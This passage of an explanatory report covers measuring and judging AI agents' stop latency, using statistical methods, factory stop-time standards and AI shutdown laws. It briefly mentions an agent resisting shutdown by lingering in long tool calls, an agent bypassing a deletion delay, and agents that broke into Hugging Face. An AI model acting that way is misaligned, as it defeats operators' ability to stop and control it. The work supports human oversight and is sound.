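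This problem doesn't arise for agents with logged halt times as long as the tester only calculates means, because the group means, weighted by size, always average to the overall mean. Shuffling is still useful for checking whether two regimes differ. Suppose a test has 270 stops during writing and 30 during tool calls, and the tool-call stops are 5 seconds slower on average. The tester can shuffle the regime labels 1,000 times and count how often the 30 stops labeled as tool calls average at least 5 seconds slower than the rest. If that happens in 200 of the 1,000 shuffles, the difference could easily be due to chance.

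Runs of the same task are not independent, so if one task supplied ten of the tool-call stops, the shuffle should give all ten the same label. Otherwise, a difference between two tasks can look like a difference between regimes.

### Splitting by time

Sometimes conditions change gradually, and the data has no label marking the change. People who expect a stop signal may respond more slowly as a session goes on. An agent's steps may also take longer as its conversation grows or the vendor's servers get busier.

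In the 2013 simulations by Verbruggen and colleagues, steep slowing made the integration method underestimate the stopping time, and splitting the session into four blocks removed nearly all of the error. The error occurs because the tracking procedure lags behind the slowing. The main part of the go time rose from about 400 to 1,000 milliseconds over 240 trials, or about 10 milliseconds between one stop trial and the next. With 50-millisecond steps, the stop-signal delay can rise that fast on average only if 60 percent of stops succeed.

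The integration method works with a 40 percent failure rate if the go times stay the same. They nearly do within one short block, so the 40th percentile is only slightly below the median. Over the whole session, the go times get slower, which puts the 40th percentile much further below the median. Subtracting the mean delay from that percentile gives a stopping time that is too short.

The error can also create a false relationship between caution and stopping. In another set of simulations, Verbruggen and colleagues gave each simulated person a different amount of slowing, unrelated to how fast they stopped. When the go times had a short tail and the whole session was analysed at once, people who slowed down more appeared to stop faster, with a correlation of −0.45. Splitting the session into blocks brought the correlation to −0.01.

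Verbruggen and colleagues suggest blocks of about 40 to 80 trials, a quarter of them stop trials. Smaller blocks give noisy estimates, and the bias starts to return in larger ones. Blocks don't help the mean method. If every block has the same number of stop trials, the method gives exactly the same answer as it does without blocks, which was 63 milliseconds too long in the simulations with the most slowing.

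Each simulated block had only 15 stops, about as many as each group had in the study by Soltanifar and colleagues. The average of the four blocks' estimates was still accurate, because the integration method has no prior that would push every estimate in the same direction. Estimates from small groups are therefore always noisy but not necessarily biased.

The tester should choose the block boundaries before looking at the latencies. If a log records the event that caused the change, such as a compaction, it is better to split there than at an arbitrary time, because a block that contains stops from both before and after a compaction still pools two regimes.

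### Splitting without labels

Someone outside the vendor's system may have the latencies but no record of what the agent was doing. Mixture fitting tries to recover the regimes from the latencies alone. With two regimes, the density of latencies at time t is

f(t) = w₁f₁(t) + w₂f₂(t)

where f₁ and f₂ are the densities in the two regimes and w₁ and w₂ are their shares of the stops. The tester assumes a shape for each regime and looks for the shares and parameters that make the observed latencies most probable.

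A common way to do this starts with a guess at each regime's share of stops and mean halting time. Suppose the current guess matches the earlier agent, which halts in 1 second on average during writing and 60 seconds during tool calls, with 10 percent of stops arriving during tool calls. A stop that took 1 second then has a 0.5 percent chance of coming from a tool call. The chance is 20 percent for a stop that took 5 seconds and 97 percent for one that took 10 seconds. The method uses these probabilities as weights to calculate new shares and means, then recalculates the probabilities, and repeats both steps until the values stop changing.

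The method counts the 5-second stop as one fifth of a tool-call stop and four fifths of a writing stop, instead of assigning it to a single regime.

One regime may consist of stops that never take effect, as in the model of trigger failures.

The main weakness of mixture fitting is that the result depends on the distribution shapes the tester assumes. If the latencies have a single skewed distribution and the tester assumes bell curves, the fit may need a second bell curve to cover the long tail. The tester would then report a slow regime that doesn't exist. Adding a component never makes the best fit worse, so the tester needs a rule for when to stop, such as stopping when another component doesn't improve predictions of new trials. A component is only a group of similar latencies, so it may combine two operating regimes or cover only part of one.

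Plotting the latencies before any fitting can help. For this agent, an ordinary histogram falls steadily from left to right, but a histogram of the logarithm of the latencies has one peak near 1 second and a smaller one near 60 seconds.

### Curves that cross at one point

Another test for a mixture makes no assumption about the regimes' shapes. It relies on the fixed-point property, which Falmagne described in 1968. Suppose a tester gives the same agent three workloads that differ only in how often it uses tools. The percentage of stops that end per second, at three moments after the stop signal, would be:

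| Share of stops during tool calls | At 1 second | At 4.16 seconds | At 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 19 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 87% | 6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

All three density curves pass through the same point at 4.16 seconds. The proof takes one line. If the two regimes have the same density c at some time t₀, then a mixture with share p of the first regime has density

pc + (1 − p)c = c

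whatever the value of p.

Other changes don't usually produce a common crossing. *How to Assess the Existence of Competing Strategies in Cognitive Tasks* (van Maanen, de Jong and van Rijn, 2014) gives the example of three bell curves with the same width and means of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.8. Two such curves cross halfway between their means, so the three pairs cross at 1.4, 2.0 and 2.2. An agent's stopping times would show a similar pattern if a busier server slowed every stop by the same amount, rather than changing how often stops were slow.

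To test for the property, van Maanen and colleagues draw a smooth density curve for each person in each of three conditions and find where each pair of curves crosses. They then compare how likely the data are if the pairs cross at the same time on average and if they don't. They applied the test to an earlier experiment in which 20 people switched between two tasks. One theory holds that people prepare fully for a switch on some trials and not at all on others, so that conditions differ only in how often people prepare. The data were 3.4 times as likely if the average crossing times were the same as if they differed, which modestly supports the theory.

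Two years later, van Maanen, Couto and Lebreton (2016), in *Three Boundary Conditions for Computing the Fixed-Point Property in Binary Mixture Data*, described three situations in which the result is hard to interpret. First, if the conditions barely differ, the test may support a fixed point because the curves are nearly identical, so the researcher should check beforehand that the conditions differ. Second, if the two regimes are far apart, few observations fall between them and random noise can hide the crossing, though the two separate peaks are then already good evidence of a mixture. Third, if a condition changes the regimes themselves as well as their shares, the crossing can move even though a mixture is present.

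The last problem is likely with agents, because a workload with more tool calls may also have longer ones, which would change f₂ as well as its share. The same problem arose in *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options*, a study of people making economic choices. Its discussion reports support for a fixed point when comparing stages of the session, but not when comparing levels of time pressure. The second result could mean that there was no mixture, or that time pressure changed something besides the proportions.

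The test is also not very accurate. Couto, Lebreton and van Maanen (2023), in *Specificity and sensitivity of the fixed-point test for binary mixture distributions*, used response times from 44 people who chose between lotteries, sometimes by calculating which was worth more and sometimes by following their own preference. Because they knew which instruction applied to each trial, they could build some data sets in which the mix of the two trial types changed between conditions and others in which it stayed the same. The best average score for telling the two kinds of data set apart was 64 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

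People also got faster during the session. When the researchers drew each condition from a different part of the session, the score fell to between 42 and 44 percent, which is no better than guessing. A tester who runs all the tool-heavy workloads in the afternoon could make the same mistake, so tool-heavy workloads should alternate with the others.

A successful test shows that two regimes exist, but it doesn't measure how slow either one is, and it doesn't cover agents with three or more regimes. The test is most useful to an outsider who can vary the workload but can't see the log. A tester who controls the harness should record the regime of every stop instead.

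### How finely to split

With good labels, a tester could divide the trials further, for example by splitting tool calls into web searches, database queries and test suites, and then splitting each of those by stop channel. But every division leaves fewer trials in each group.

If a tester records about 300 stops and none exceeds the time limit, the tester can conclude with 95 percent confidence that no more than 1 percent of all stops are too slow. Dividing those stops equally among six regimes leaves 50 in each, which raises the upper bound for each regime to 5.8 percent. With 30 regimes of ten stops each, the bound is 26 percent.

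Splitting the data finely also exaggerates the differences between regimes. If a tester sends ten stops during each of 12 tools, and every tool has exponential stop latencies with a mean of 10 seconds, the slowest tool in the test will average nearly 16 seconds and the fastest less than 6. Some tool will always look slowest, so the tester might spend a week fixing one that is no slower than the others. Sending a new set of stops during that tool would reveal the mistake, because its new average would probably be close to 10 seconds.

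Splitting the trials into groups is worthwhile if there is a reason to expect different stopping behaviour, such as a tool that ignores cancellation. The tester should choose the split before seeing the results. If an unexpected group of slow stops suggests another split, the tester should check it with new trials.

### Sharing information between regimes

A hierarchical model, such as the group version of the ex-Gaussian method, is a compromise between pooling all the trials and analysing each regime alone. It pulls each regime's estimate towards the average across regimes, most strongly when the regime has few trials.

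In the simplest version, the estimate for a regime is a weighted average of its own mean and the mean of all the regimes. The weight on its own mean is

n / (n + s²/b²)

where n is its number of trials, s is the standard deviation of latencies within a regime, and b is the standard deviation of the true means between regimes.

Suppose stops average 30 seconds across an agent's tools, with s = 30 and b = 10 seconds, so that s²/b² = 9. If three stops during database queries average 70 seconds, that average gets a weight of 3/12, or a quarter, and the model's estimate is 30 + 40/4 = 40 seconds. If 27 stops had averaged 70 seconds, the weight would be 27/36, or three quarters, and the estimate would be 60 seconds. For the 12 identical tools, the model would move the slowest and fastest averages most of the way back towards 10 seconds.

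The individual curves in the study by Soltanifar and colleagues seem to need this kind of help. The researchers decided against the usual hierarchical method for the ex-Gaussian because it assumes that μ, σ and τ are unrelated across people. In their fits, people with a high value of one parameter tended to have high values of the others, with correlations from 0.20 to 0.95. They therefore fitted each person separately and fed the estimates into a second model that allowed for correlations. With that model, the overall mean was 152 milliseconds for the single curve and 195 for the mixture, and a gap of 44 milliseconds remained.

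That second model can't show whether the gap is real, because it treats the first set of estimates as data. If small groups and flat priors inflated those estimates, the inflation carries over to the second model. A model that analysed all the trials together and allowed for correlations could reduce the inflation, because a prior that extends to 2,000 milliseconds would no longer influence estimates based on each person's few stops.

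Estimates of stopping time depend heavily on which regimes share information. Data on stops during database queries may help a tester estimate stopping times during web searches, since both involve waiting for another computer. Data on stops during writing is probably of little use for either. If the model treats all these regimes as similar, hundreds of quick stops during writing can pull down the estimate for a rare, slow tool.

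Even among similar tools, the estimate of 40 seconds is much too low if stops during the database query really average 70 seconds. The tester should report the three raw latencies next to the model's estimate and send more stops while that tool is running. If 81 stops averaged 70 seconds, they would have 90 percent of the weight and the estimate would be 66 seconds.

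## Reporting a halting time and judging whether it is short enough

Once a tester has an estimate for each regime, someone who may have had no part in the test has to decide whether the agent stops quickly enough. A claim such as "halts in 0.8 seconds" doesn't give that person enough information. That figure is the correct pooled median for the imaginary agent that takes a minute, on average, to halt during tool calls.

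### What to report

A useful report contains at least the following:

- the events that start and end the clock, and the evidence that nothing more could happen after the end event
- the stop channel and the exact wording of the stop message
- the versions of the model, harness and tools, and the dates of the test
- the operating regimes, the share of the operator's stops that arrive in each, and where those shares come from
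- the number of trials and of different tasks in each regime, and how long the tester watched each run
- the share of stops in each regime that never took effect
- the median and at least one upper percentile for each regime, with confidence limits
- a pooled figure, if the tester wants one, next to the figures for the regimes

The table below shows what the results could look like for that agent, which halts in 1 second on average while writing text. The tester sent 300 stops in each regime, each during a different task, and watched every run for 30 minutes. All the runs halted. For simplicity, the estimates equal the true values. Times are in seconds, and the numbers in brackets are 95 percent upper confidence limits.

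| Regime | Share of operator's stops | Trials | Never halted | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing text | 90% | 300 | 0% (1.0%) | 0.7 (0.8) | 4.6 (6.3) |
| Tool calls | 10% | 300 | 0% (1.0%) | 42 (48) | 276 (377) |
| Pooled, weighted | 100% | 600 | 0% (0.9%) | 0.8 (0.9) | 138 (158) |

The upper limit for each regime's 99th percentile is the slowest of its 300 stops. With fewer than 299 trials, the slowest stop is too likely to fall below the true 99th percentile to serve as the limit, so the tester has to assume a shape for the tail of the distribution or leave the limit out.

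The pooled 99th percentile is less certain than it looks beside the one for tool calls, because its limit of 158 seconds assumes that the operator's mix of stops is known exactly. If 20 percent of stops arrived during tool calls instead of 10 percent, the pooled figure would be 180 seconds.

If 6 of the 300 tool-call runs had finished their tasks despite the stop, the tester should write "none" for that regime's 99th percentile, because 2 percent of stops never took effect. If the 6 runs were still going when the tester stopped watching, the entry should be "over 30 minutes".

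### From seconds to lost files

If the agent deletes 3 files a second until it halts, it deletes about 21 files at its mean latency of 6.9 seconds and 414 at its 99th-percentile latency of 138 seconds.

The mean is the right figure for someone who pays for the total damage from many stops. Over 1,000 stops, the agent would delete about 20,700 files, however unevenly the losses are spread across those stops. Someone with one irreplaceable archive should care more about the 1 percent chance of losing over 414 files in a single stop.

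Multiplying the average rate of damage by the average latency can give a badly wrong estimate when the rate differs between regimes. If the agent deletes 30 files a second during tool calls and none while writing, the average rate when a stop arrives is still 3 a second. But the mean loss is 0.1 × 30 × 60 = 180 files, almost nine times the earlier figure, because the agent deletes files only in the regime where it is slow to halt. The tester should calculate the damage for each regime first and then average the results.

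Damage may also accelerate, for instance if the agent keeps starting new processes that delete files. Suppose the total damage is proportional to the square of the latency. The agent's squared latencies average 722, while the square of its mean latency is only 48, so the average damage is 15 times the damage at the mean latency.

The damage the agent can do is sometimes limited. If the folder contains 200 files, the agent empties it in 67 seconds, and a stop that takes ten minutes does no more harm than one that takes 67 seconds. The figure to report is then the share of stops that take at least 67 seconds, which is 3.3 percent.

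The same arithmetic can produce a deadline. An owner who is losing 3 files a second and can tolerate losing 180 needs the agent to halt within 60 seconds.

### The worst regime or the weighted percentile

Suppose the owner requires 95 percent of stops to take effect within those 60 seconds. When the regimes are weighted by the operator's mix, 96.3 percent of stops do, so the agent passes. But only 63 percent do during tool calls, its worst regime, so the agent fails if the owner judges it by that regime.

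A weighted percentile makes sense when an operator sends many stops, can repair the damage from each, and has logs of when they arrive. Judging by the worst regime could then lead engineers to spend months on a regime that accounts for one stop in a thousand. If the tester has split the data finely, that regime may also rank worst only by chance.

The weighted percentile is weak because it depends on the weights. This agent passes only if less than 13.6 percent of stops arrive during tool calls. Few operators have seen enough emergencies to know that share, and ordinary stops may be a poor guide to it. An agent that resisted shutdown could also raise the share by spending more time in long tool calls.

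Judging by the worst regime avoids the problem, because an agent that meets the deadline in every regime meets it for any mix of stops. This rule is better for shutdown, where a single slow stop may be unacceptable. The owner can reasonably leave out a regime in which the agent can't do damage, such as a search with read-only access. If the worst-regime rule is too hard to satisfy, the next best option is to calculate the weighted percentile for every plausible mix and use the highest.

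The verdict should also account for the confidence limits. ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022), a standard on judging whether something meets a specified limit, bases the decision on an uncertainty interval and allows for an inconclusive result. Suppose the owner wants 99 percent of stops during tool calls to take effect within five minutes (300 seconds). The estimated 99th percentile is 276 seconds, but its confidence limits are about 230 and 377, so the test is inconclusive. The agent does meet the requirement, but so narrowly that a test would need about 5,000 stops for an 80 percent chance of showing it. Putting a shorter time limit on the tool would probably take less work.

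### How factories time a stop

Makers of industrial machinery have to solve a similar problem. A press that shapes metal can crush a hand, so it may have a light curtain, a set of beams that triggers a stop when a hand breaks one of them. The press must halt before the hand reaches it, and safety standards turn that requirement into a distance:

distance = speed of the hand × total stopping time + an allowance for how far the hand gets before the curtain detects it

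If a hand moves at 2 metres a second and the total stopping time is 0.2 seconds, the curtain must be at least 40 centimetres from the danger, plus the allowance. This is the same calculation as for the deleted files, except that it gives a distance instead of an amount of damage.

In a German bachelor's thesis on measuring a hydraulic press, von Hebel describes the procedure in the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, the international standard for these distances. The tester triggers the emergency stop while the press is moving at full speed and times how long the press takes to stop. After ten repetitions, the tester takes the longest time or the mean plus three standard deviations, whichever is higher, and adds the light curtain's own response time.

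American rules combine the readings differently. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2013) covers presses that start a stroke automatically when the light curtain is clear. The tester averages at least 25 stops from each of three crankshaft positions, with the brake new, half worn and 90 percent worn. The safety distance uses the longest average among the three positions, plus time for the sensor, the controls and further brake wear. A trade article, ISHN's *Measuring devices keep equipment in a safe performance mode*, describes a simpler practice of taking at least ten readings and using their mean.

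These rules call for testing under the conditions where stopping takes longest, an approach that suits agents well. An appendix to the American rule, reproduced by J. J. Keller, calls for testing with the heaviest upper die the owner plans to use in the press. It also tells owners to base the distance calculation on stops during the downstroke, rather than on the normal stops at the top of the stroke that the brake monitor measures. If users mostly interrupt an agent between steps, a log of its everyday stops has the same limitation as the brake monitor.

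The ISO rule's statistics are less suitable for agents. If a press's stopping times follow a bell curve, only about 1 stop in 700 takes longer than the mean plus three standard deviations. For the imaginary agent during tool calls, that limit is 240 seconds, and 1 stop in 55 takes longer. Taking the slowest of ten readings isn't safe either, because the next stop has a 1 in 11 chance of being slower, whatever the shape of the distribution. If a tester sent ten stops in the operator's usual mix, there would be a 35 percent chance that none arrived during a tool call, in which case the ISO rule would typically give about 4 seconds. The mean time for stops during tool calls is an even worse limit, because 37 percent of those stops take longer.

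The current edition of ISO 13855, *Safety of machinery* (2024), defines response time as a maximum that typically includes tolerances for measurement error and for conditions such as friction. The overall response time ends when the system achieves the "intended risk reduction", which may happen while parts are still moving. According to the standard, a hazard can also move when the machine's parts do not, as with a rotating laser beam. Similarly, an agent that has lost all its permissions may be harmless even though it is still writing text. A dangerous job that an agent started may also keep running after the agent exits.

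Machines also need retesting. The American rule requires a new certification every year, or sooner if the hardware or operating conditions change significantly. *Testing Stopping Performance*, from a Universal Robots manual, tells users to test periodically because longer stopping times may require different safeguards. It exempts cases where safety is based on the robot's own stop-time or stop-distance limits, because the robot monitors those continuously. Agents need testing more than once a year because their software changes much more often. OpenClaw's list of stop phrases, for example, changed the day after Yue's post. A tester should repeat at least a short version of the test after each update to the model, harness or tools, and log the latency of every real stop in between.

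A factory that can't make its press stop faster can move the light curtain further away. An agent's owner could get a similar margin by delaying each deletion. With a 138-second delay, the agent would halt in 99 percent of stops before the system carried out any deletion requested after the stop signal, and the operator could cancel the deletions still waiting. This works only if the agent can't bypass the delay.

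### What AI rules demand

The main AI laws have no comparable measurement rule. Perez found binding requirements about stopping in only seven of forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. According to Perez, none of the seven fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may resume.

The EU AI Act's "stop" button requirement, in Article 14, does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier delayed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include those used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside products such as machinery and medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Cuatrecasas'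 *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 14 is in the second section.

A technical standard could still supply the time limit that Article 14 lacks. Data Protection Report says the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to finish the standards for high-risk systems, and that companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with the Act. Anyone writing such a standard would have to decide what the Act means by a halt "in a safe state". An agent that stops immediately while moving a database may leave it unusable, but restoring the old copy first takes longer. A tester could report both the time to the last harmful effect and the time to reach the safe state.

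US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, but it has not become law. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop inference (running the model to produce output), and to cut off users or shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a serious incident.

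The bill sets many deadlines, but none for the halt itself. A company would have 15 days to report an incident and 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The company would have to confirm "as soon as practicable" that it had carried out the order. Violating an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. The bill also calls for voluntary standards on shutting systems down, due within 180 days of it becoming law, and these could include a halting time.

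Stopping inference would not cancel jobs that the model had already queued on other machines. The bill requires the government to use an audit, system records or an inspection to verify that a company has carried out an order. Those checks could find leftover jobs if the order covered them.

### OpenAI's thirty minutes

One developer, OpenAI, has published its own time limit. It expanded the automated monitoring of its research after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm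 is false.

Pausing by default is sensible because uncertainty then leads to a stop instead of a longer discussion. But the 30 minutes are for people to respond, before the stop latency begins. If the alert and the decision each took the full 30 minutes, an agent deleting 3 files a second would delete 10,800 files before anyone told it to halt. A 138-second stop would add 414 more, or about 4 percent.

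With delays that long, the operator would gain far more from a faster decision than from a faster halt. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI is working toward "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It also reports OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, early enough for even a slow response. If software sent the stop as soon as it detected a severe problem, there would be no half-hour wait for human review, and the agent's own stop latency would make up much more of the remaining delay.
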